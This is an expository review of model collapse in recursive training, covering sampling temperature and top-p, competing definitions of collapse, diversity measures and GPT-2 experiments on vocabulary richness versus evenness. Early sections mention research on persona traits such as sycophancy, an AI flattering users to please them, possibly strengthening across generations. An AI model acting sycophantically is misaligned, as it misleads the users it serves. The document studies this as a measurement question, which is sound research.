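# Measuring diversity loss and persona sharpening when language models train on their own output

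## Training a model on its own output, and what can be measured

Recursive training means generating text with a language model, training the next model on that text, and repeating. One round of generating and training is called a generation, and the starting model is generation 0. The loop can arise by accident, because people publish model-written text on the web and developers collect training data there. Developers also increasingly create it on purpose by training one model on examples written by another.

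Over several generations, the output can become less diverse as stock phrases replace rare words and uncommon opinions. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate concern about character, that a model's mild habit of flattering users might grow a little stronger with each generation. Whether a loss of diversity is a sign of this depends on exactly what was measured, which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

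### From probabilities to text

A language model takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write in the standard way:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

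Training adjusts the model to make the texts in the training set more probable. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Temperature is one of two settings that affect which token the program draws. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the likely tokens and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%, which gives about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%. At 0.3, the last token's probability falls to 0.04%, or about one draw in 2,600, compared with one in 20 at a temperature of 1.

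Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens instead of reweighting them as temperature does. The program ranks the tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.9, the example keeps three tokens, which have a combined probability of 95%, and the fourth can never appear.

Temperature and top-p don't change the model that generates the text, but they affect what the next model learns by changing the text it is trained on. Xie and Hu warn that low temperature and very small top-p remove rare events from this text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence. It reports running the loop at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, and where synthetic data replaced the old data, error rose faster at 0.3. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov,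 Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which brought the subject to wide attention, used beam search to generate the text for its language experiment. Beam search tracks the most probable continuations (five in this case) instead of sampling at random, so the text was already skewed towards probable wording before any model was trained on it.

### The loop and its variants

Shumailov and colleagues formally define the training data for each new generation as a mixture. A share α comes from the newest model, a share β from the distribution that supplied the previous round's data, and a share γ from the original data, with α + β + γ = 1. Their theorems set β and γ to zero, so each model trains only on its predecessor's output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this case fully synthetic and calls a loop that mixes in real data partially synthetic.

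How much a model degrades depends heavily on how much of the original data stays in its training set. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model (Meta's OPT-125m) on its own versions of Wikipedia text, and it degraded only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories. At every model size and both temperatures, error on held-out stories rose over the generations when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

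Accumulating data also makes the training set bigger, which could by itself explain the result. In a control experiment, synthetic data still replaced all the earlier data, but the training set grew at the same rate as when data accumulated. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment also came from models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, consider replacement unrealistic because people don't delete existing web data after training a model. They describe a middle case, accumulate-subsample, in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on only a portion of it. Error seems to stabilise in this case, though nobody had proved it. Their objection to replacement is a good one for models trained on the web at large, but it is weaker for a developer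 who fine-tunes on a freshly generated batch, because each new batch replaces the last. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies another arrangement, in which several models train on one another's outputs.

The result also depends on which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) each generation starts from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues initialised a new model for each generation, while Shumailov and colleagues started each generation from a pre-trained model. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), each generation continues from its predecessor's weights and trains on a fresh batch of human data and older batches that the models have rewritten once per generation.

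How much this matters depends on the training method, and two methods recur in the experiments. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains an existing model on prompts paired with answers, raising the probability of each answer's tokens. The model learns only by imitation, because the data doesn't mark any answer as one to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The parameter β (unrelated to the mixing share above) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

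In Roe and colleagues' SFT runs, each cycle restarted from the initial model, so changes could pass from one cycle to the next only through the synthetic text. In their main DPO runs, each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the initial one, so every round pushed the model further from its starting point. Trait scores, which rate how strongly answers show a given trait, rose reliably in these continuing runs but mostly didn't rise when the same DPO procedure restarted from the initial weights each cycle. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

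Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model whose developers had initialised it from its predecessor's weights in this way, but they were writing about pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Roe and colleagues are writing about the later stage, in which a provider may keep updating a deployed model on user feedback. It is much easier to imagine each round of training starting from the previous round's weights at that stage.

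### What "collapse" means

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process, with two stages, in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail, the many outcomes that each have a low probability. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance, though under this definition a model could reach late collapse with its variance intact. The mathematics of resampling explains why the rare outcomes disappear first.

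Other authors mean other things by the word. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions:

- Three concern error on real data. It rises catastrophically, or it rises at all, or it grows without limit.
- Four concern the shape of the output. Variance shrinks towards zero; whole clusters of the original data vanish or blur together; the tail disappears; or the model produces material that the original data would never have contained.
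- One concerns scaling, the rate at which extra training data improves a model.

These definitions differ in substance, so the same result can satisfy one and fail another. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two teams had disagreed over a single figure. An image generator's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said that collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising.

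The error-based definitions are a poor guide to diversity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, which is said to avoid collapse, the error rose only slowly, but the faces still became less varied. The main differences, such as gender, survived, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

The definitions also do not all describe narrowing. In Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, later generations produced more text that the first model rated as probable, which looks like narrowing. But they also produced a longer tail of errors, text that the first model would never have written. A single diversity number would have to average over both changes.

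Model collapse is also different from mode collapse, in which a generative model fails to cover the variety in its data and keeps returning a few typical outputs. Researchers first described mode collapse in image generators, and it can occur in a single training run. Recursive training can cause it, but so can ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained versions had lower diversity on average across 15 tasks. However, their quality was higher on two summarisation tasks, where they won 83–95% of comparisons and the base model won 26–48%. A model with low diversity may therefore never have been trained on its own output, and may still perform well.

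### Three quantities that share a name

"Diversity" can refer to at least three measurable things.

The next-token distribution at one position in a text shows how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. An experimenter can read it from the model without generating anything, but it is only loosely related to how varied the finished answers are. If a 100-token answer starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and every later token is then certain, the average uncertainty is only 0.01 bits per token, yet the model gives two opposite answers. Conversely, a model can have uncertainty at every position and still produce only paraphrases of one opinion.

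Within-prompt diversity is how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same prompt many times. Across-prompt diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ.

A small example shows how much these last two can differ. Two models are each asked to name a cat, a boat, a café and a band. Model A always calls the cat Juniper, the boat Marlow, the café Saffron and the band Otto. Model B picks one of those four names at random, whatever the request. If each model answers each request 100 times and B's draws come out even, both models produce each name 100 times. Any measure computed only from the pooled names then gives them the same score, even though A has no within-prompt diversity and B's answers don't depend on the request.

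Entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is, makes the bookkeeping exact:

H(answer) = H(answer | prompt) + I(answer; prompt)

The left side is the diversity of the pool. The right side adds the average diversity within a prompt to the mutual information, which is the part of the diversity that depends on the prompt. Four equally common names have a diversity of 2 bits, so the sum is 0 + 2 for model A and 2 + 0 for model B. If B were generation 0 and A were generation 5, the pooled figure would not change, even though the model had gone from varying its answers to the same prompt to always giving the same answer.

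Researchers usually compute diversity separately for each prompt and then average the results, so that differences between questions are not counted as differences between answers. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) does this with up to 32 responses per question from each model. The professional prompt writers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) seem to have reached the same distinction independently. They separated the variety of outputs for one input from the differences they saw when they changed the prompt, and one complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another.

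How much of the variance comes from each source depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gave ten creative prompts to twelve models, 100 times each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling from the same model on the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, so a difference between two model generations may be sampling noise if the comparison uses only one answer from each.

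A single answer can also contain variety. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes diversity between responses from pluralism within a response, and notes that current models tend towards the latter. A model that answers a political question with the same balanced list of four positions every time has almost no within-prompt diversity, but it has lost no viewpoints. Dhingra adds that whether variety is desirable depends on the task, since some questions, such as what the capital of France is, have only one correct answer.

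### Where a persona trait comes in

None of these quantities measures what the answers are like. A persona trait is a recurring disposition or manner, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or the mystical, effusive tone that Roe and colleagues label "bliss". If we picture each answer as a point and the trait as a direction, diversity is how spread out the points are, and the strength of the trait is how far their centre lies along that direction.

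The average and the spread of a model's scores can change independently. Suppose four answers score 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for sycophancy. If a later generation's answers all score 50, the spread falls to zero but the average stays the same. If they score 40, 60, 80 and 100, the average rises by 20 points but the spread stays the same.

There is still reason to suspect that narrower output and stronger traits are connected. A training loop that over-copies the most common kind of answer will strengthen a trait if those answers show it, and weaken a trait that appears mainly in rare answers. The question is which of these happens in practice, and whether narrower output is ever enough to conclude that a trait has grown stronger.

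## Shrinking variance and disappearing rare outcomes

In the simplest version of recursive training, we draw some numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, and repeat the process with the new curve. The curve tends to get narrower over the generations, even if every step is done correctly. The same arithmetic applies to words, and the rare ones disappear first.

### Refitting a bell curve

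A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has a mean μ and a variance σ². The usual way to fit one is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed sample most probable. For N numbers, this gives the sample mean x̄ and the variance estimate

s² = (1/N) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

This estimate is slightly too small on average, because x̄ is the centre of this particular sample and the numbers lie closer to it than to the true mean. Rewriting the formula shows by how much:

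s² = (1/N) × Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term averages σ² and the second averages σ²/N, so the expected value of s² is σ²(1 − 1/N). The next generation draws from the narrower curve and loses another 1/N of the remaining variance on average, so the expected variance after m generations is σ²(1 − 1/N)^m. With N = 100, about 90% of the variance remains after 10 generations and 37% after 100. With N = 1,000,000, ten generations remove about 0.001%.

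Dividing by N − 1 instead of N removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. The variance still shrinks in most runs, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually below 1. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One of each multiplies the variance by 0.75, so a run with equal numbers of both loses a quarter of its variance every two generations. The average across runs stays at σ² only because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

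For N = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the unbiased estimate. With the maximum likelihood estimate, the median is about 13%, well below the average of 37%. A single run is therefore likely to narrow more than the formula for the average suggests.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a more general theorem, for data in any number of dimensions. The original data can have any distribution, as long as the sample has some variance. Each generation fits a Gaussian with unbiased estimates of the mean and covariance, draws a fixed number of samples from it, and passes on nothing else. (The original article misstated this last condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.) The theorem shows that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and that the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original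 distribution grows without limit. This measure is roughly the average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

It is easy to assume that the distance grows because the variance disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues show that it doesn't. The distance splits into a term for the means and a term for the spreads, and only the first grows without limit, because the fitted mean wanders at random from one generation to the next. (They write that the second term goes to zero. It actually stays finite and above zero, since the original distribution still has its variance, but their argument survives this.)

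The unlimited growth also depends on using the unbiased estimate. With maximum likelihood, the wandering slows down as the variance shrinks, and the two effects balance exactly:

expected variance + expected squared displacement of the mean = original variance

In other words, each run loses its internal variety, and the runs come to differ from one another instead.

How quickly the standard deviation shrinks depends on the sample size N. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4N−1)), where σ₀ is its starting value. For N = 100, this guarantees at least a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below σ₀/10 after about 2,100 generations. The bound is loose, since the median run reaches that level after about 450. Both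 figures grow roughly in proportion to N, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow at realistic sample sizes.

### How a rare item drops out

Text is made of separate items, such as words, so the relevant model is a list of probabilities, one for each item. Maximum likelihood sets each probability to the item's frequency in the sample. An item of probability p is absent from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N. If p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the item appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

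An item missing from the sample gets a probability of zero, so no later generation can draw it. It returns only if someone adds fresh data or smooths the estimates by reserving a little probability for unseen items. A neural language model does something like this automatically, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. However, top-p sampling sets the smallest probabilities to zero.

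The chance that a sample misses an item depends almost entirely on the item's expected count, pN. It is about 37% for an expected count of one, 5% for three and 0.005% for ten. An item that survives the first generation can still disappear later, because the next generation starts from whatever count the item happened to get. An item that starts with an expected count of one disappears within five generations in about 73% of runs, and within ten in about 84%.

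Suresh and colleagues prove that an item with c occurrences in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A word that occurs 10 times therefore has at least an even chance of surviving 14 generations, and a word that occurs 1,000 times has at least an even chance of surviving 1,400. The number of generations a word survives is roughly proportional to its original count.

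They also tested the theory on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, starting from Wikipedia text and generating a million tokens per generation. The predicted number of surviving distinct tokens was close to the observed number, even though the proof covers only models that treat each word separately. The number of distinct words can therefore fall long before the frequencies of common words change noticeably.

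### The chance that two draws coincide

A single number can summarise the whole list of probabilities: S, the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same item. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities, and it reaches 1 when only one item is left. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* gives its expected value after m generations:

S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m × (1 − S₀)

Drawing two items from a fitted model amounts to picking two of its N training samples with replacement. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same sample, so the items match. Otherwise, they are two independent draws from the previous model. The expected chance of drawing two different items is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, as is the variance of the bell curve.

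*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* nonetheless concludes that collapse is fairly quick, whereas Suresh and colleagues conclude that it is slow, mainly because they count different things. In the first paper's model, N is the number of times one particular context occurs in the training data, and the items are the tokens that could follow it. Even in a corpus of billions of tokens, most sequences of several words occur only a few times. For a context with N = 10, 52 possible next tokens and a starting S of 0.1, the expected time until only one token remains is between about 9 and 82 generations. The simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to N, as the lower bound does.

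The statistical model treats every context separately, but a neural language model applies what it learns from one context to similar ones. Its effective N is therefore probably larger than the count for an exact context and smaller than the size of the whole corpus.

### Constant expected shares

Under pure resampling, common items do not gain share on average, even though rare items disappear. An item with share p has an expected count of pN in the next sample of N items, so its expected share remains p in every later generation. A rare item disappears in most runs but grows in a few others, and on average the gains exactly offset the losses. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

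The process stops only when one item has a share of 1 and all others have a share of 0. Because an item's expected share is still its starting share, p, the probability that it ends at 1 must also be p. An item that starts with a 20% share therefore takes over in 20% of runs and disappears in the other 80%. Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 runs from this starting share with N = 100, and the share reached 0 or 1 in every run.

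A fall in diversity doesn't show which item has become more common, and this would also be true for a trait that changed only through resampling.

This result requires each generation to copy the last without bias, and sampling settings often break that condition. Even with unlimited samples, sampling each generation at a temperature of 0.5 always drives the more common of two answers toward 100%. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% in three generations.

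Training can introduce bias too. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error:

- Statistical error comes from having a finite sample.
- Expressivity error arises when the model can't represent the distribution, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two humps.
- Approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the choice of training objective.

The derivations above cover only statistical error. The other two kinds of error do not vanish with more data, and they can push the shares in the same direction every time. Over ten generations with a large sample, resampling barely changes the frequencies of common items. If common phrasing visibly takes over that quickly, as in Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, the decoding method and the training errors are more likely causes than chance.

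### Truncated tails and scaling curves

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study how a missing tail affects a model's ability to learn. They assume that item frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, with the frequency of the item at rank i proportional to i^(−β) and β above 1. Their simplest learner memorises the right answer for every item in its training data and fails on all others, so its error is the probability that a real item was not in that data.

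With T training examples from the true distribution, the error falls in proportion to T^(−(1−1/β)). For β = 1.5, that is T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. On logarithmic axes, this scaling curve is a straight line.

Now suppose that the training data comes from a model that produces only the k most common items, because of top-p sampling for instance. The learner can never learn the rest, so a second term appears:

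error ≈ T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1))

The second term doesn't depend on T, so the curve flattens as T grows. For β = 1.5 and k = 100, ignoring constant factors, the error levels off at about 0.1, and extra data stops helping after roughly 1,000 examples. For k = 10,000, it levels off at about 0.01 after roughly a million examples.

A finite training set cuts off the tail of the distribution even without deliberate truncation. The T₀ examples used to train a generator typically include items only down to a rank of about T₀^(1/β), which is 10,000 for a million examples and β = 1.5. Each further generation trained on T₀ examples adds an error term of the same size. If every generation uses as much data as the final learner, five generations of synthetic data give about six times the error of clean data. If the earlier models each have 1,000 times as much data as the final learner, each generation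 adds only a tenth of the error of clean data.

Low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off. A temperature of τ changes the exponent from β to β/τ, so at a temperature of 0.5 an exponent of 1.5 becomes 3. The error still falls as data is added, but halving it now takes 64 times as much data instead of eight. (The paper's text attributes this thinning to temperatures above 1, but its formula gives it for temperatures below 1, as one would expect.)

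Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by training a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. Large divisors are rare in this task, so they form the tail. When the training data came from an earlier model, the gains from adding more data tapered off, and the new model failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on clean data learned. They also report that the theory's predictions held when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia text.

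### When data accumulate

Most of these results assume that each generation discards all earlier data, but real pipelines usually keep old data and add to it. If every generation adds N samples to a growing pool, the m-th batch makes up 1/m of the pool, so its sampling error shifts the pool's frequencies by only 1/m as much. The expected loss of variance depends on the square of that shift, so the m-th batch multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(Nm²) instead of 1 − 1/N. The expected chance of drawing two different items shrinks by the same factor.

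The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss of variance is limited. If the pool starts with 100 human samples and each generation adds 100 synthetic ones, more than 99% of the expected variance remains however long the loop runs. Items in the original sample also can't disappear from the pool, because the pool keeps all the original data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a matching result for linear regression, in which each generation fits a line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) to noisy values that the previous model generated. When new data replace old, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error. When data accumulate, the error is never more than 1.64 times the first generation's. If each generation trains only on synthetic data from its predecessor but the dataset keeps growing, the multiple is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which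 grows slowly but without limit. This fits their language-model control, where a growing dataset slowed the damage but didn't stop it.

Retaining a fixed set of human data also limits the loss of diversity. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* considers a version of the loop in which each generation trains on the same N human samples plus synthetic samples from the latest model. The paper's formula implies that, however much synthetic data is used, the expected chance of drawing two different items never falls more than about 1/(2N + 1) below its first-generation level. For N = 100, the loss is at most about 0.5%.

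The distribution can still shift while its diversity stays the same. In simulations with 100 human samples, adding more synthetic data left S roughly constant but moved the probabilities further from those of the first model. The paper recommends using exponentially less synthetic data than human data to keep this deviation small. This recommendation is probably overcautious because it is based on an upper bound on the deviation rather than the deviation itself.

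How far back the retained data go also matters. In another set of simulations with only ten samples per generation, training on the last few generations' output delayed the loss of all but one item but didn't prevent it. When each model drew its ten samples from all earlier generations, including the original data, only one of 100 runs was down to a single item after 500 generations. This setup closely resembles the accumulate-subsample case that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

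All of this is reassuring about sampling error, but not about other kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models lost some variety even though the data accumulated, and sampling error in a dataset of 200,000 photographs is far too small to explain the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can readily avoid several of the most alarming forms of collapse, but they still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

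Later work suggests that synthetic data can harm a model even when error doesn't grow over the generations. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and co-workers of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result that error stays bounded over generations, because bounded error doesn't have to keep falling as data is added.

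Strong collapse is harder to reconcile with *A Tale of Tails*, where even a small share of human data eventually restores progress. In that model, if a fraction π of the data is human, the error stays flat until about k^β/π examples and then falls again. For k = 100 and β = 1.5, 1% human data would end the plateau after roughly 100,000 examples. But the synthetic data in this model is incomplete but never wrong, so the human data only has to fill the gaps. In practice, synthetic data can also be wrong, and *Context Collapse* notes that larger models can make strong collapse worse by overfitting to imperceptible artefacts in it.

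The kind of synthetic text also seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines a single round of large-scale training. Models trained on rephrased text showed no degradation at foreseeable scales, while models trained on textbook-style synthetic text showed patterns like those in the collapse literature. This may be because a rephrased document keeps the rare facts and topics of its source, whereas a model writing a textbook has to supply them itself. With only one round, the paper doesn't test whether rephrasing would remain safe if each generation rephrased the last one's output.

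## Counting words and repeated phrases

Resampling alone removes rare words from a model's output but leaves the expected shares of the common words unchanged. Researchers count the words and phrases in generated text to test whether real models behave this way. Some counts depend mainly on richness, the number of distinct words, and others on evenness, how similar the frequencies of those words are. Richness and evenness can move in opposite directions during recursive training, so one sound measure of diversity can fall while another rises.

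### Word types and entropies

Linguists call each distinct word a type. The type-token ratio divides the number of types, V, by the total number of words, N:

TTR = V / N

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because new words become scarcer. A common correction is to average it over windows of fixed length. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), for example, slides a 500-token window along the text from each source. It leaves out a source that publishes in Russian, because Russian words take many more forms than English ones, which inflates the count of types.

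The type-token ratio treats a word that occurs once and a word that occurs a thousand times alike. Rényi entropy lets the researcher choose how much weight common words get. If pᵢ is the share of the text that word i takes up, the entropy of order α is

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) × log₂ Σ pᵢ^α

Four orders are in regular use:

- **Order 0** is H₀ = log₂ V, which depends only on the number of types.
- **Order 1**, the limit as α approaches 1, is Shannon entropy, H₁ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.
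- **Order 2** is collision entropy, H₂ = −log₂ Σ pᵢ². The sum is S, the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same.
- **Infinite order** is min-entropy, H∞ = −log₂ (max pᵢ), which depends only on the commonest word.

If every word is equally common, all four entropies are equal. Otherwise they get smaller as the order rises. All are in bits, so losing half the word types lowers H₀ by one bit, and halving the chance that two randomly drawn words match raises H₂ by one bit.

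Yule's K, an older measure from literary statistics, uses the number of times fᵢ that each word occurs:

K = 10⁴ × (Σ fᵢ² − N) / N²

This equals 10⁴ × (S − 1/N). For texts of the same length, K therefore falls exactly when collision entropy rises, so a study that reports both gives the same information twice.

Two texts of 16 words each show how the measures can disagree. Neither is a sensible piece of writing, but the formulas ignore that.

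- **Text A:** the cat the dog the owl the fox the hen the pig the cow the bee
- **Text B:** cat cat dog cat owl cat fox dog dog owl dog fox owl owl fox fox

| Measure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Word types | 9 | 4 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| H₀ | 3.17 | 2 |
| H₁ | 2.50 | 2 |
| H₂ | 1.83 | 2 |
| H∞ | 1 | 2 |
| Yule's K | 2,188 | 1,875 |
| Unique share of two-word sequences | 1 | 1 |

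Text B has fewer than half as many types as text A, but it uses its four words equally often, while half of text A is the word "the". From A to B, the entropies of orders 0 and 1 fall, and those of order 2 and infinite order rise. The last row is the same for both texts because neither repeats a pair of words.

### GPT-2 trained on its own output

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found the same kind of disagreement in GPT-2, a small English model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. In each generation, the current model continued 256 short passages from five public-domain books, including *Emma* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, writing up to 176 tokens for each, and then trained on its output. Srivastava first ran 15 combinations of temperature and top-p, then added five more temperatures near 1. Each of the 20 settings ran for nine generations with each of five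 random seeds.

These settings applied only to the text used for training. To measure the models, Srivastava sampled from all of them at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95.

When training text was sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the first 13,000 words from generation 9 contained 24% fewer distinct words than those from generation 0. But collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, so two randomly chosen words were about half as likely to match. In the full-length texts, the number of distinct words fell by 43% and collision entropy rose by 0.94 bits.

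The next table gives the average changes in the full-length texts at six training temperatures, all without truncation. The entropies are in bits.

| Training temperature | Word types | H₀ | H₁ | H₂ | H∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 |
| 0.90 | −87% | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 |
| 1.00 | −43% | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 |
| 1.10 | +85% | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 |
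| 1.25 | +172% | +1.44 | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 |
| 1.50 | +248% | +1.80 | +4.87 | +7.25 | +7.37 |

Low temperatures reduce all four entropies and high temperatures raise them. Each switches from loss to gain at a different temperature: min-entropy at 0.927, collision entropy at 0.962, Shannon entropy at 0.997 and richness at 1.035. Between 0.927 and 1.035, a range that includes the ordinary setting of 1, the model loses word types while its most common word becomes less dominant.

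The third decimals aren't reliable, because Srivastava located the crossings by drawing straight lines between measured temperatures. Adding more temperatures moved the collision entropy crossing from 0.949 to 0.962. The order of the crossings is much more reliable. It held in all 4,000 random resamplings of the five seeds and when the full-length texts were cut to 13,000 words (0.936, 0.963, 0.990 and 1.022). Srivastava then fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with five new seeds, which gave crossings at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032.

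Truncation has a much larger effect than the choice between these orders. At a temperature of 1, lowering the training top-p from 1 to 0.8 increased the loss of types from 43% to 95% and turned the gain in collision entropy into a loss of 1.22 bits. A higher temperature can offset this. With top-p at 0.8, the change in collision entropy went from a loss to a gain at a temperature of about 1.13, and the change in the number of types did so at about 1.24. With top-p at 0.6, these temperatures were about 1.29 and 1.45. The number of types can fall again at higher temperatures. At a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 1.5, the model had 23% fewer types than at the start, although collision entropy was 4.48 bits higher.

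None of this follows from the resampling theory. With unlimited samples and no truncation, every entropy above order 0 would switch between falling and rising at a temperature of exactly 1, and the number of types would never change. With finite samples at a temperature of 1, the expected chance that two words match should rise slightly in each generation. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.0078 to 0.0041. Training errors are a more likely cause than random sampling.

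Srivastava reproduced part of the pattern in a simulation without a neural network. The simulation repeatedly applied temperature scaling, made 13,000 random draws and refitted, reserving a little probability for every possible word. Min-entropy again turned before richness, but at temperatures of about 0.99 and 1.13, and the crossings for min-entropy and collision entropy were too close to separate. The order in GPT-2 is therefore an experimental finding that nobody has derived.

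### The role of function words

The gain in evenness came from function words, the small grammatical words that hold sentences together. At a training temperature of 1, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words at generation 0 to 1.8% at generation 9. Collision entropy squares each word's share, which gives common words extra weight. At generation 0, "the" contributed almost a third of the chance that two randomly chosen words match, and its decline explains a little over half of the fall in that chance.

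The ten most common words at generation 0 were "the", "to", "and", "of", "a", "in", "I", "that", "it" and "he". Together they account for 104% of the fall, and a slight rise in the rest of the vocabulary offsets the extra 4%.

When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words and compared what remained, all four entropies fell. Richness dropped by 0.97 bits, Shannon entropy by 0.97, collision entropy by 0.39 and min-entropy by 0.69. The remaining vocabulary had become smaller and more concentrated, but the concentration didn't show when function words were counted. Few readers would call a text more diverse just because it had dropped most uses of "the". The loss may simply mean that the grammar was breaking down. Word counts can't establish this, but the models also became worse at predicting human text.

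This also affects the windowed type-token ratio. At a training temperature of 1, the ratio in 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841 even though the total number of types fell by 43%. Most repetition in a window that short comes from function words, so the ratio rises when they become less common. Using short windows corrects for text length, but the resulting ratio is closer to a measure of evenness than of vocabulary size.

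Training on human text can also make richness fall and min-entropy rise, so this pattern is not a signature of recursive training. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, richness fell by 0.64 bits and min-entropy rose by 0.43, yet the models became better at predicting a novel they hadn't trained on. A later comparison matched the amount of training in the human-text and recursive runs. A rule that looked for clear changes in opposite directions flagged all five models trained on human text and all five trained on their own output, but none of the five that received no training. The pattern shows that the word distribution has changed, but not whether the change did any harm.

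### Other models and languages

Srivastava repeated the temperature sweep in five more settings. One used GPT-2 again but trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The others were OLMo-2-1B, also with LoRA, and versions of GPT-2 for German, Hindi and Chinese.

| Setting | Min-entropy turns | Richness turns |
|---|---|---|
| English GPT-2, all weights trained | 0.93 | 1.03 |
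| English GPT-2, LoRA | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| OLMo-2-1B, LoRA | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Hindi GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Min-entropy changed direction before richness in all five, and the two middle orders did so between them, in the expected sequence. But the range over which these changes occur varies with the training setup. At a temperature of 1, English GPT-2 loses types when all its weights are trained and gains them under LoRA, so there is no general rule for how that temperature affects vocabulary.

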